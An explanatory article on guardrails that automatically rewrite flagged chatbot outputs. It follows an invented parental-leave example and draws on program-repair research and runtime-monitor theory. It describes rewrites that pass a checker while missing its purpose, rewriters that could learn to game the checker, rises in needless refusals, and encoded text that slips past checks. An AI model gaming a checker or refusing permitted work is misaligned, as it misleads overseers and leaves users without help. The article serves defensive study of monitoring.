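# Automatic repairs of AI outputs that pass the check but miss its purpose

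## Passing a check and meeting its purpose

A guardrail is software around an AI model that checks the model's inputs or outputs and acts on what it finds. Companies use guardrails to stop chatbots from giving dangerous instructions, leaking personal data or misstating company policy. The checker is the part of the guardrail that passes or rejects an input or output. It may be a search pattern for credit-card numbers, a classifier, a second language model used as a judge, a logic engine with a set of rules, or a suite of software tests. A flagged output is one that the checker rejects.

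The guardrail can then block the flagged output, so that the user gets a refusal or an error message. It can retry, discarding the output and asking the model for a new one. It can redact the offending words and deliver the rest. Or it can have a language model rewrite the flagged text, usually with the reason for the rejection, and send the new version to the checker. Developers can often choose among these actions in a settings list. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, a documentation page for a guardrail toolkit, lists an action that repeats the request with a note about the failed criterion, another that uses a program to edit the text (for instance by deleting sentences that look hallucinated), and another that returns nothing.

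A repair is an automatic change to a flagged output, meant to make it acceptable. Rewriting is the repair with the most freedom, since the rewriter may change anything in the text. That freedom is useful, but it also means the rewriter can produce text that passes the check without serving its purpose. The subject here is how often that happens and how anyone could tell.

### The rewriting loop

Stripped down, a guardrail that rewrites runs these five lines:

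```
1  answer = model(question)
2  verdict, objection = checker(question, answer)
3  while verdict is "flagged" and attempts remain:
4      answer = rewriter(question, answer, objection)
5      verdict, objection = checker(question, answer)
```

Line 1 produces the draft and line 2 checks it. The objection is whatever the checker reports about the fault, such as a rule, a category like "hate", or a sentence of explanation. Line 4 sends the objection to the rewriter, and line 5 checks the result. The user gets the answer if it passes, or a fallback, typically a refusal, if the attempts run out.

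Designs differ mainly in the limit and the fallback. Amazon's cloud division AWS sells a logic-based checker, and AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a limit of typically two to five rounds, followed by the best attempt with a warning or by a default message. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, a study from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, allow one rewrite and block the reply if the filter flags it again. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, write the loop as an equation. If *r*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the answer after *t* rewrites and *q* the user's question, then

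*r*⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = *R*(*q*, *r*⁽ᵗ⁾, *F*⁽ᵗ⁾),

where *R* is the rewriter and *F*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the wording of the few policies on which the checker scored the last answer highest for a violation. The same checker then scores the new answer. A "safe" verdict ends the loop, and after a fixed number of failed attempts the user gets a refusal.

In all these designs, the same checker flags the original output and decides whether the rewrite passes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this provides "consistency with the deployed filter, not ground-truth safety". If the filter misses a harmful response, that response reaches the user, whether or not it has been rewritten.

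Blocking an output leaves the user without an answer, which is one reason to rewrite it instead. Hu and colleagues measure a system's usefulness as the share of user turns that end with a harmless, relevant answer. A filter that only blocks can remove answers from that count but never add one, so on this measure it can't beat having no filter. A rewrite can add to the count by turning a harmful answer into a good one. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, add that, for the operator, discarding outputs and starting again takes time and computing power and makes the service worse. A long answer with one bad sentence may also be mostly what the user needed. These are good reasons to rewrite, but they all assume that the rewrite is a good answer and not merely one that passes the check.

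### A question about parental leave

The following example is invented, though its checker works like the AWS product. A company runs a chatbot for its staff. The staff handbook gives parental leave to full-time employees with 12 months' service, and they must apply at least 30 days ahead. A woman who has worked there full-time for two years asks whether she can take the leave. The draft answer says she is not eligible, which is wrong.

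The checker is a logic engine, and it works in two steps. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes them: language models first translate the question and the answer into values for a fixed list of variables, and a solver then compares those values with the rules. The invented company has set up three variables and one rule:

fullTime AND monthsOfService ≥ 12 ⇒ eligible

The question gives fullTime = true and monthsOfService = 24, and the draft gives eligible = false. Under the rule, those facts require eligible = true, so the checker correctly flags the draft as a contradiction. But whoever set up the checker left out the notice period, so no variable represents it.

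Here are three rewrites, all of which pass:

| Rewrite | What the checker tests | What the employee gets |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "You are eligible. Apply at least 30 days before your leave starts." | eligible = true | The right answer |
| (b) "Eligibility depends on policy. Please ask HR." | Nothing | No answer |
| (c) "You are eligible. Apply the day before your leave starts." | eligible = true | A missed deadline |

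Only (a) is correct. Rewrite (c) passes because the checker proves only the half of it that has a variable. AWS warns of this in its documentation with the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may come out as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. The verdict alone would not reveal the gap in (c), but the product also lists the parts of a text that it could not translate, so a careful developer could find "apply the day before" among the unchecked claims.

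Rewrite (b), by contrast, passes because it contains no claim to test. When text matches none of the policy's variables, AWS suggests either serving it without logical validation or leaving it to other parts of the guardrail. The invented company serves it without logical validation. A model could produce (b) without any intent to evade the check. A model told that it broke a rule may well write something vague, and in its sample rewriting prompt AWS invites the model to explain what further information it needs if it cannot answer accurately.

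The company could catch (c) by adding a variable for days of notice. Catching (b) is harder, because a rule that every answer must make a testable claim would also flag every honest "I don't know".

### What program repair has to offer

Software engineers ran into this problem well before chatbots had guardrails. Researchers in automatic program repair build tools that fix bugs without a programmer. A tool starts with a buggy program and a test suite, a collection of inputs with their expected outputs. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the tool searches for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes all the tests pass. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) divides the work into locating the suspicious code, generating candidate patches, and running the tests to reject bad candidates. *Automatic Software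 Repair* (Monperrus, 2018), a survey of the field, explains that GenProg, an influential early tool, generates candidates by deleting, adding and replacing code, and takes the new code from elsewhere in the same program. Newer tools use a language model to generate the patch.

This corresponds closely to guardrails, with the test suite as the checker, the failing test as the objection, and the patch as the rewrite. The field's term for a patch that passes is "plausible", which *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) defines as producing correct outputs for every input in the test suite. The equivalent for any kind of output is a passing repair, which is a repair the checker accepts.

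A repair must do more than pass the check to be correct. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ties correctness to the requirement that the program behave as intended across everything it is meant to handle, only part of which a finite test suite samples. This model suits text better than the more convenient one in some program-repair papers, which count a plausible patch as correct if it behaves the same as the developers' own patch. A chatbot's answer seldom has an official version to match, and (a) would be just as good in other words. For text, then, a correct repair is one that passes the check, meets the goal behind it, and still serves the output's original purpose.

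*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) defines a patch as overfitting when it fits the given tests but does not generalise to untested situations. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) give a toy example in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*. A function should add *x* and *y*, but it subtracts *y* from *x* when *x* is 10. Suppose the suite has two tests: 5 and 5 should give 10, and 10 and 8 should give 18. The second fails. A tool could make both pass with the patch "if *x* is 10, return 18". Now 10 and 3 give 18 instead of 13. The patch also breaks 10 and 0, which used to give the right answer because subtracting 0 is the same as adding it, and now give 18.

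That patch has both of the faults that Yu and colleagues distinguish. Incomplete fixing means that a patch repairs the program's behavior on only some of the inputs it originally got wrong, and regression introduction means that the patch breaks its behavior on any input it originally got right. A patch can pass every test and still have either fault or both, because the tests cover only a few inputs of each kind.

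### Three ways to go wrong

Rewritten text has close relatives of these two faults, and a third that starts with the checker.

A **residual violation** is a passing repair in which the problem remains but the checker does not detect it. It is the counterpart of incomplete fixing, and (c) is an example. The repair in (c) corrects the original mistake by telling the employee that she is eligible, but the answer still disagrees with the handbook, and the purpose of the check was to make answers agree with it. The error is now in a part of the answer for which the checker has no variable.

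**Lost content** occurs when a repair passes the check by removing what the user needed, as (b) does. In program repair, Qi and colleagues found that most plausible patches from GenProg and two similar tools only deleted functionality. Deleting a buggy feature is an easy way to pass when few tests exercise it. A rewriter can pass just as easily by making the text vague. Hu and colleagues generally favour rewriting, but their manual review found that some of their rewrites on sensitive subjects left out support information that may have mattered for the user's safety.

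A **needless change** is a repair of an output that was fine but was flagged by mistake. Suppose the chatbot's first draft was (a), and the checker misread "two years" as monthsOfService = 2. AWS warns that a vaguely described variable can cause trouble with this conversion from years to months. The rule then no longer proves that the employee is eligible, so the draft goes to the rewriter, which may well produce "You will be eligible after 12 months' service". That sentence agrees with the rule and passes. But the employee has served 24 months, so the new answer is worse for her than the draft it replaced. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" in a well-known program repair benchmark were deliberate changes to what the software did, with nothing to fix.

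### Where the comparison breaks

A program turns inputs into outputs, so a sceptic can always test it on an input that nobody has tried before. The chatbot's answer (c) is a fixed piece of text for one reader and takes no inputs. A sceptic can only ask more questions about the same words, such as whether they get the deadline right, and somebody has to think of those questions.

*Synapse* (2026) falls between the two cases. It applies program repair to text, but the text is an AI agent's instructions, so the system can test a patch by running the agent on questions. Its patches failed in ways familiar from code repair. One patch was an instruction to return several rows only when they tie, but the agent still gave the same wrong two-name answer to a question with one correct name. Another patch corrected three answers but broke six that had been right. Running the agent on other questions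 revealed the second failure, but a guardrail that rewrites a single reply has no other questions to run.

That points to a second difference, which is probably more important for guardrails. In software, the failing test identifies the bug, and the tests that already pass guard against new damage. Monperrus calls these the bug oracle and the regression oracle, where an oracle is whatever decides what the right result is. A guardrail's checker often does only the first job. The leave chatbot has a rule against wrong statements about eligibility, but no rule requiring an answer to the employee's yes-or-no question. A patch that deletes a feature might fail a test of that feature, but the chatbot has no comparable test that rewrite (b) could fail.

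The requirements are vaguer too. Program repair also deals with loose specifications, and Monperrus includes natural-language documents and unwritten expectations, such as that a program should not crash. But someone who knows the intended behaviour can usually say whether 10 and 3 should make 13. It is harder to say whether "apply about a month ahead" correctly states a 30-day rule. One reviewer might accept it as ordinary speech, while another might object that an employee who applies on 1 February for leave from 1 March gives only 28 days' notice in most years. The final decision in such cases has to come from adjudication, a reasoned human judgment of whether the repair meets the requirement, with "uncertain" as an allowed answer.

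The judgment also has to come from outside the loop. Wu and colleagues argue that a test no longer counts as unseen validation once its failure message or repeated pass-or-fail results have guided the revision of a patch. The content and verdicts of a held-out check must have had no influence on the repair, which rules out the checker in a rewriting loop, since its objections shape the rewrite. In Bei and colleagues' system, the influence starts in training, because the policy memory behind the checker's verdicts also selects the rewriter's training examples. For the leave chatbot, an HR officer could provide a held-out check by comparing a sample of delivered answers with the handbook, as long as nobody tunes the rewriter on her findings and then counts the same answers again.

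## How guardrails rewrite flagged outputs

Line 4 of the rewriting loop sends a flagged answer to a rewriter, which may be a short program that blanks out a phone number, the model that wrote the draft, or a second model trained for the job. Whether a repair that passes the check is also correct depends a good deal on how much information the rewriter gets about the fault and how much of the text it is allowed to change.

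The designs that use a language model have a precursor in Constitutional AI, a training method published in 2022 by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. In this method, a model answers harmful requests, criticises its own answers in the light of a written principle, and revises them. The researchers then trained a model on the revised answers. No checker had to accept a revision, and no user received one. A bad revision matters more in a guardrail, where a user receives it as the answer, than in training, where it is one example among thousands.

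| Design | What the rewriter receives | What it may change | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact or replace spans | The text and the position of each match | The matched words | Usually a single pass |
| Discard and retry | The question again | Everything | A draft passes, or the attempts run out |
| Return the objection to the same model | The question, the objection and usually the draft | Everything | A draft passes, or the attempts run out (sometimes after one) |
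| Use a separate rewriting model | The flagged text, often with the objection | Everything | The same |
| Edit or regenerate risky tokens | The text and a risk score | A few tokens, or one block of text | A judge accepts the text, or the editing budget runs out |
| Interrupt and repair in place | The unfinished answer and the type of harm | Words the user has not yet seen | The model finishes writing |

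### Redacting and retrying

A redactor needs only the location of the problem. If a pattern for card numbers matches 16 digits, a program replaces them with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The placeholder doesn't match the pattern, so the repair always passes, and a pass rate near 100% is no evidence that it worked. The easiest way to pass is to remove only the match, even if the rest of the text gives away the same information. If a checker looks for names, a redactor might turn "Dr Okafor, the only heart surgeon in town, has depression" into "NAME, the only heart surgeon in town, has depression", which still identifies the surgeon to anyone in town.

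Deleting whole sentences, as one Guardrails AI option does with suspected hallucinations, can also remove information the reader needs. Suppose a draft reads, "Take one tablet every six hours. Never take more than four a day." If the checker finds no source for the second sentence and a program deletes it, the answer passes the check but is more dangerous because it no longer states the daily limit.

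When an application discards and retries, it sends the same question again and keeps the first draft that passes, without repairing the flagged one. This helps only if the model's output varies. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always picks its most probable next word, so the second draft will normally be the same as the first. Since the model gets no feedback, it can't tailor its drafts to the checker's weak points. But the application will also keep a bad draft that the checker misses, and each retry is another chance of producing one.

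### Handing the objection to a model

More often, developers tell the model what was wrong. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, do this with a logic engine as part of the checker. A language model, Phi-3, drafts an answer. The same model then assesses a list of statements about the exchange, such as that the request is harmful or that the answer is a refusal. For each statement, the software takes the probabilities *q*ᵀ and *q*ᶠ that the model's next word is "True" or "False" and computes

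*p* = *q*ᵀ / (*q*ᵀ + *q*ᶠ).

A logic program combines these values into a probability for each kind of violation. If any rule about unsafe help scores above 0.5, the program recommends refusing or rewriting. If none does, but a rule about needless refusal scores above 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer. Otherwise it recommends keeping the draft. Phi-3 then writes the final answer with the result in its prompt, and the process ends without a second check.

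Unlike the parental-leave chatbot, PL-Guard therefore has a rule against unhelpful answers, but the rule did not prevent them. Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. A different model, Qwen3.5, graded the final answers. Unsafe help fell from 22.0% of the unsafe prompts to 0.5%, but needless refusals and restrictions rose from 2.0% of the safe prompts (5 prompts) to 14.4% (36 prompts). A simpler version, which sent a judging model's objection back to Phi-3 without any logic engine, left 6.0% unsafe help and 5.2% needless refusals. Refusing is the easiest way to satisfy an objection about harm, and in PL-Guard the rules about harm take priority over the rules about refusal.

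Rewriting only uncertain answers might limit the damage from rewriting. In *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model judges its own answer and gives a confidence score, which determines whether the answer is accepted, refused or, if the model is uncertain, revised. Because the same model writes and judges the answer, a harmful draft goes out unchanged if the model is wrongly confident that it is safe.

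A separate rewriter doesn't have to correct its own mistakes, and one rewriter can serve many chatbots. PolicyMem, whose loop appeared above as an equation, trains such a rewriter. But a rewriter that is rewarded whenever the checker passes its text may learn to use phrasing the checker accepts, which could be bland, all-purpose caution, instead of fixing the answer. A separate rewriter may also have less information than the original model. Without the staff handbook, it could delete "you are not eligible" from the leave answer but would have no basis for choosing the correct replacement.

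### Editing the risky words

Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and fills them in over many steps, in any order. That makes it easy to blank out a few words in the middle of a finished text and have the model fill them in again.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, use such a model, LLaDA-Guard, both to find the words that need changing and to replace them. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable a text is under the label "unsafe" and how probable it is under the label "safe". The score is

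*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe),

so a positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. The software then masks one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and computes

Δᵢ = *s* − *s*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾,

where *s*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the score with token *i* masked. A large Δᵢ marks a token that pushes the text towards "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard masks the tokens with the largest values and fills the gaps under the label "safe". A second guard model, Qwen3Guard, judges the result. If it still objects, LLaDA-Guard masks more tokens, up to a fixed budget.

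The experiment used users' prompts, but the method would also apply to model outputs. One prompt was a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world. The edited version was a request for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe", which is safe and grammatical but on a different subject. Changing the subject is the easiest way for this kind of repair to pass the check, and it takes only a few words.

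At the largest budget, rewriting converted 99.0% of prompts to safe ones on XSTest, 55.0% on ToxicChat and 17.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Lek and colleagues report an average of 60.7%, but these three figures average 57.0%. A prompt counted as converted if Qwen3Guard accepted the rewritten text. The same model was used to end the loop and score the outcome, and no score measured whether the prompt kept its meaning. By that standard, the question about the universe counts as a success. Lek and colleagues describe the rewriting experiment as a proof of concept.

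*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a system that intervenes while the model is still writing its answer. In the experiments, the model writes up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. After the first block, a small classifier uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the answer is unsafe. If the probability is too high, the system masks the whole block and 80% of the user's prompt, and the model fills both in again. As it does, the system shifts the activations in a direction calculated from the difference between refusals and harmful answers.

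The guardrail reopens text because tokens that look risky tend to stay that way. Lee and colleagues studied successful jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safety training. Of the tokens that looked risky when the model settled on them, 80% still looked risky 32 steps later. But the classifier runs only once, so it can't catch harm that begins after the first block. The shift in activations also pushes the model towards refusing, which makes a refusal the easiest repair. And with most of the prompt masked, the model may answer a different question from the one the user asked.

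The gains depended heavily on the model and the attack. For one set of harmful requests, the average success rate of three attacks on the model LLaDA-8B fell from 41.4% to 22.7%, though an attack designed for diffusion models still worked 63.4% of the time. On another model, Dream-7B, the average fell only from 18.5% to 17.3%.

### Interrupting an answer

Many chatbots show their answers word by word, so a guardrail that has to examine the complete text first makes the user wait. In *Sanitize Your Responses*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Self-Sanitize, which repairs an answer while the user is reading it. They designed it mainly for leaks of private information.

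A small classifier examines the model's activations at every token. When the average probability of harm over the last few tokens crosses a threshold, the system stops the model. It holds the newest tokens in a cache before showing them, so it can delete them without the user noticing. It then inserts an instruction suited to the type of leak, and the model continues from the last word the user saw.

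The repair can't change text the user has already read. If that text is "The author of these comments is a nurse in", the model can withhold the city but not the profession. Early detection therefore matters. Fu and colleagues found that their classifier was right about 97% of the time and needed fewer than 10 tokens with most models. It needed more with LLaMA-2, probably because that model opens with polite padding before the leak.

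When attackers tried to get a model to infer personal attributes, such as age or location, their average accuracy across four models fell from 45% to 3%. Scores on a general conversation test fell only from 7.05 to 7.04 out of 10. Neither result shows how good the repaired answers were. The first test counts a refusal as a success because it leaks nothing, and the ordinary conversation in the second should seldom trigger a repair.

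### A worked case: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The parental-leave example is modelled on Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS product that uses a logic engine to find problems in an answer, which a language model can then act on. The checks only report these problems, so the developer's application has to decide whether to serve, rewrite or block the answer.

To set up the checks, a developer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts rules and variables from it. Each variable has a plain-language description, which AWS calls the most important factor in translating text accurately. Several language models then independently translate each question and answer into premises and claims. Premises are facts and conditions, such as that the employee works full-time. Claims are the assertions to test, such as that she is eligible. The share of models that agree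 on a translation is its confidence score, and the developer sets the minimum score.

The solver, which works out whether logical statements can all be true together, is mathematically sound, but its result is only as good as the translation. Each check returns one or more of seven findings:

| Finding | Meaning | AWS's advice |
|---|---|---|
| valid | The premises and rules prove the claims | Serve the answer |
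| invalid | The claims contradict the rules | Rewrite; block if repeated attempts fail |
| satisfiable | The claims are true under some conditions only | Add the missing conditions, or ask the user |
| impossible | The premises contradict each other, or the rules conflict | Ask the user; if the problem persists, inspect the rules |
| translationAmbiguous | The translating models disagree | Ask the user |
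| tooComplex | The text exceeds the engine's limits | Break it up, or send a fallback message |
| noTranslations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | Serve it without logical validation, or use other guardrails |

In the leave example, the finding is invalid because the first draft claims that the employee is not eligible. The application puts the draft, the premises, the claim and the contradicted rule into a rewriting prompt. AWS's template for this prompt instructs the model to make the answer consistent with the policy, keep the same helpful tone, and either answer accurately or explain what it needs to know.

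AWS also advises developers to give the model the source document or the full set of rules. For the leave chatbot, the choice matters because the 30-day notice period is in the handbook but not in the rules. A model given only the rules would have to guess when the employee should apply, or leave that out. AWS's sample chatbot puts the policy content into its prompts, although AWS says a live product would typically use the original document.

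AWS gives inconsistent advice about what to do if no rewrite is valid within the recommended two to five rounds. In its table of findings, it advises blocking an answer that stays invalid, but the loop in its diagram ends by returning the best response with a warning. A developer who follows the diagram could send the employee an answer that the solver has just shown to contradict the rules.

### What a "valid" verdict leaves out

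As rewrite (c) showed, a valid finding covers only the translated claims. When an answer produces several findings, the application acts on the worst one. AWS's written ranking runs from translationAmbiguous (worst) to valid (best) and omits noTranslations. The sample code ranks noTranslations as the best result, above valid.

The probable outcomes below for the three rewrites of the leave answer are inferred from the documentation and are not reported failures.

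| Rewrite | Likely findings | Overall result in the sample code |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "You are eligible. Apply at least 30 days before your leave starts." | valid, plus noTranslations for the second sentence | valid |
| (b) "Eligibility depends on policy. Please ask HR." | noTranslations | noTranslations |
| (c) "You are eligible. Apply the day before your leave starts." | valid, plus noTranslations for the second sentence | valid |

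Whether (b) reaches the user depends largely on which AWS advice the developer follows. AWS's table of findings treats noTranslations as a sign that the text is off-topic. *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, an AWS technical reference page, says the finding can also occur when the text is relevant but the policy has no variables for it. AWS's concepts page tells developers to treat the finding as a warning signal. A developer who copied the sample code and the table would serve (b) directly. One who followed the flow diagram, where only a valid answer goes straight to the user, might send it back for another rewrite. The translating models might also interpret "depends on policy" as a claim that could be true or false, in which case the finding would be satisfiable and the loop would continue.

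Rewrite (c) is a harder problem because its findings are the same as those for (a). In both answers, the advice on when to apply is untranslated, so a developer who inspects untranslated claims will learn where to look but not which answer is wrong. Blocking every answer with an untranslated claim would block the correct one too. It would be better to notice the gap in the policy before launch. AWS produces a report on each new policy that includes a score for how much of the source document the rules cover, and a low score might have led somebody to the missing notice period.

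A rewrite may also pass because the model invents a premise. Suppose a second employee asks about leave without mentioning how long he has worked there. "You are eligible" is then satisfiable, because it holds only for someone with enough service. The correct repair adds the condition, "You are eligible if you have worked here full-time for at least 12 months." But the model might write, "Since you have worked here full-time for over a year, you are eligible." The system identifies which statements are premises, and a premise can come from the answer. If it treats the "since" clause as a premise, the conclusion follows and the answer is valid, even though the model made up the employee's history. This too is an inference from how AWS describes translation.

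Sometimes the system doesn't check the answer at all. With one of AWS's interfaces, a developer who forgets to tag the text for checking gets no error message, only a usage count of zero. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also warns that if part of a text is encoded, the system may not evaluate any of it. One example it gives is percent-encoding, which web links use for spaces and special characters. Read literally, this warning means that a rewrite with a percent-encoded link to the leave form could go unchecked.

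Wrong rules can also let a wrong answer pass. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a chatbot that tells a part-time employee with eight months' service that they qualify for parental leave. The translation is correct, but the finding is valid because no rule excludes part-time staff. AWS's remedy is another repair loop, in which the software proposes a change to the rules, tries it on the developer's saved tests, and adjusts it until the failing tests pass. The change could overfit those tests, as a software patch can, so AWS requires a person to approve it and suggests checking whether the new rules still match the source document.

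### The 99% figure and the option of asking

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the post that launched the product, gives the 99% figure without a condition. AWS's later post on policy refinement limits the figure to "unambiguous translations", which excludes texts on which the translating models disagree. The figure also applies to the checker, not the rewriting loop, so it does not mean that 99% of rewritten answers are correct. The solver could make no mistakes and still let all three leave rewrites through.

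Similarly, *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes ARC, a system with the same two steps, as more than 99% sound, meaning it almost never calls an invalid statement valid. But the solver's verdict can be correct even when the translation is wrong, and *LeanGuard* (2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues on detecting such errors. Comparing verdicts with the expected results would not expose them, and a small change of wording in the next rewrite could cause the same error to produce a wrong verdict.

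When the user knows the missing information, the application can ask for it. AWS recommends this for ambiguous, satisfiable and impossible findings, and when repeated rewriting fails. A satisfiable finding comes with one scenario in which the claims are true and another in which they are false. A language model can use the difference to write one to three short questions. The application would ask the employee who left out his length of service, "How long have you worked here full-time?", and use his reply to produce and check a new answer. Replying takes him a few seconds, and the model does not need to invent his history. Asking would not help with rewrite (c), because no finding would prompt a question about the notice period.

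## What a monitor that edits outputs can guarantee

About two decades before companies put guardrails around chatbots, computer security researchers worked out what software can guarantee when it watches another program and changes what that program does. It can guarantee that every output obeys the policy, and that an output that already obeyed the policy keeps its meaning. These guarantees aren't enough for a guardrail that rewrites outputs, because they don't specify what a bad output should become, and that must be chosen every time the guardrail runs.

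### Editing a stream of actions

The theory deals with an untrusted program, such as a downloaded app, that performs a series of actions, like opening a file and then sending a message. A monitor checks each action before it takes effect. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed monitors that could only stop the program when its next action would break the policy. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extended the monitor's powers. An edit automaton is an abstract machine that reads the program's actions in order and keeps track of what has happened so far. It can let an action through, suppress it, insert actions of its own, or stop the program. For a guardrail, blocking an output corresponds to stopping the program, redacting corresponds to suppressing an action and inserting a placeholder, and rewriting can combine suppressions and insertions in any way.

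The theory covers policies that a computer can check on one sequence of actions at a time, such as "no program may open the password file", but not policies that compare several possible runs of a program. The empty sequence always counts as permitted, because a program that has done nothing has broken no rule.

Ligatti and colleagues want a monitor to satisfy two principles. Soundness means that every sequence the monitor outputs obeys the policy. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeys the policy.

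### Three definitions of enforcement

Let σ be the sequence of actions that the program attempts, *E*(σ) the sequence that the monitor *E* lets out, and *P*(σ) the statement that σ is permitted. In this slightly simplified notation, a monitor *conservatively* enforces a policy if

*P*(*E*(σ)) for every σ.

This is soundness alone, and it is very easy to achieve. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor that never emits anything conservatively enforces any property, since the empty sequence is always permitted. Similarly, a chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" to every question never breaks the rules, provided the checker accepts the refusal, but nobody would use it.

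The other two definitions keep this condition and add a version of transparency. *Precise* enforcement requires the monitor to keep in step with a good program:

if *P*(σ), then *E*(σ[..*i*]) = σ[..*i*] for every *i*,

where σ[..*i*] is the part of σ up to action *i*. The monitor has to pass on each action of a permitted sequence before it looks at the next one. That is often the right standard for interactive programs, which may need the result of one action before they can choose another.

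A monitor that must keep in step with the program can enforce fewer policies. Suppose the policy requires the program to close every file it opens. When the program opens a file, the monitor has to let the action through at once, in case a "close" follows. If the program then does nothing more, the output breaks the policy. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, when a program may perform its actions in any order, precise enforcement works only for safety properties, which are rules whose violation no later action can undo. This holds even if the monitor can suppress and insert actions. A guardrail that shows an answer word by word faces much the same restriction, and Self-Sanitize loosens it only slightly by holding back the newest tokens.

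*Effective* enforcement drops the timing and asks only that the meaning survive:

if *P*(σ), then *E*(σ) ≅ σ.

The sign ≅ stands for an equivalence that the designer chooses for the system. Closing a file twice might count as equivalent to closing it once, and opening two files in either order might count as the same. Two sequences can be equivalent only if the policy permits both or neither.

Ligatti and colleagues use a San Francisco cable car to illustrate the use of an equivalence. A passenger must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. When a passenger boards without having shown one, the monitor inserts "show ticket to driver". If the passenger later shows it to the conductor, this is harmless because showing a ticket twice counts as equivalent to showing it once.

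Ligatti and colleagues prove that any property has an edit automaton that effectively enforces it. The automaton holds back actions until the whole sequence so far is permitted, then releases them. A good sequence comes out unchanged, so the theorem holds even when equivalence means strict equality. From a bad sequence, the automaton releases only the longest permitted opening stretch, which may be empty.

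### What the definitions leave out

In the definitions of precise and effective enforcement, the only condition that ties the output to the input begins with "if *P*(σ)", so it doesn't apply when the input σ breaks the policy *P*. In that case, the output only has to satisfy *P*.

*A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) gives an example with the file-closing policy. A program opens and closes several files correctly but leaves the last one open. A sensible repair would add the missing "close", or delete the last "open" and whatever the program did with that file. But the definition equally allows a monitor to throw out the files the program closed correctly, or to replace the whole sequence with an unrelated one.

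### Two monitors at a market stall

In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) found this gap when they tried and failed to show that an edit automaton drawn by Ligatti and colleagues enforces its policy. The policy is for a small market in which a shopper who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples, in either order. If the shopper pays first, other actions such as browsing may come in between. If the shopper takes apples and doesn't pay immediately, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction. Bielova and Massacci tried to apply Ligatti and colleagues' general theorem, but the automaton constructed in the theorem's proof behaves differently from the one drawn for the market.

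Here are three of the sequences they compared. The second column is their own reading of what the English policy calls for.

| The shopper's actions | Expected output | Monitor in the drawing | Monitor from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for 1, take 1 | Pay for 1, take 1 | Take 1, pay for 1 | Pay for 1, take 1 |
| Take 1, browse, pay for 2, take 2 | Warning, browse, pay for 2, take 2 | Warning, take 2, pay for 2 | Nothing |
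| Take 1, pay for 2, take 2 | Pay for 2, take 2 | Warning | Nothing |

In the first row the shopper obeys the policy, and the two monitors' outputs differ only in order, which doesn't matter under the policy. In the second row the shopper takes an apple without paying and later buys two apples properly. The monitor in the drawing warns the shopper and lets the later purchase go through. The monitor from the proof withholds everything, because nothing the shopper does after browsing can make the whole sequence permitted. In the third row neither monitor delivers the two apples the shopper paid for.

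Bielova and Massacci conclude that both monitors effectively enforce the policy. The definition does not distinguish between them on bad input. They write of the monitor from the proof that "the only available theoretical fix is amputation".

The expected outputs are also open to argument, because the English policy doesn't always settle how to repair a violation, even though it covers only apples and payments. In the third row, Bielova and Massacci expect no warning, although the policy seems to require one when a shopper takes one apple and then pays for two. They list three of their 15 sequences as unclear. In one, a shopper pays for one apple, browses, then pays for two and takes two, and the policy doesn't specify whether the shopper is still owed an apple for the first payment.

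### Limiting how far a correction may go

Later researchers tried to directly limit what a monitor may do with bad input. Khoury and Tawbi (2011), in *Corrective Enforcement of Security Policies*, require the output to obey the policy and to preserve key elements of what the user meant the program to do. They express this with a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. In the file example, Taleb and colleagues suggest counting the files that the program opened and closed correctly, so that a monitor is not allowed to delete any of them. In the second row of the market table, a similar count of completed purchases would favour the monitor in the drawing over the one from the proof.

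Khoury and Tawbi (2015), in *Equivalence-preserving corrective enforcement of security properties*, develop a version based on an equivalence between sequences. This equivalence has to track something other than obedience to the policy, such as which purchases went through. The equivalence that Ligatti and colleagues use for good input can't work here because it never pairs a forbidden sequence with a permitted one, so no correction of a bad sequence could be equivalent to the original.

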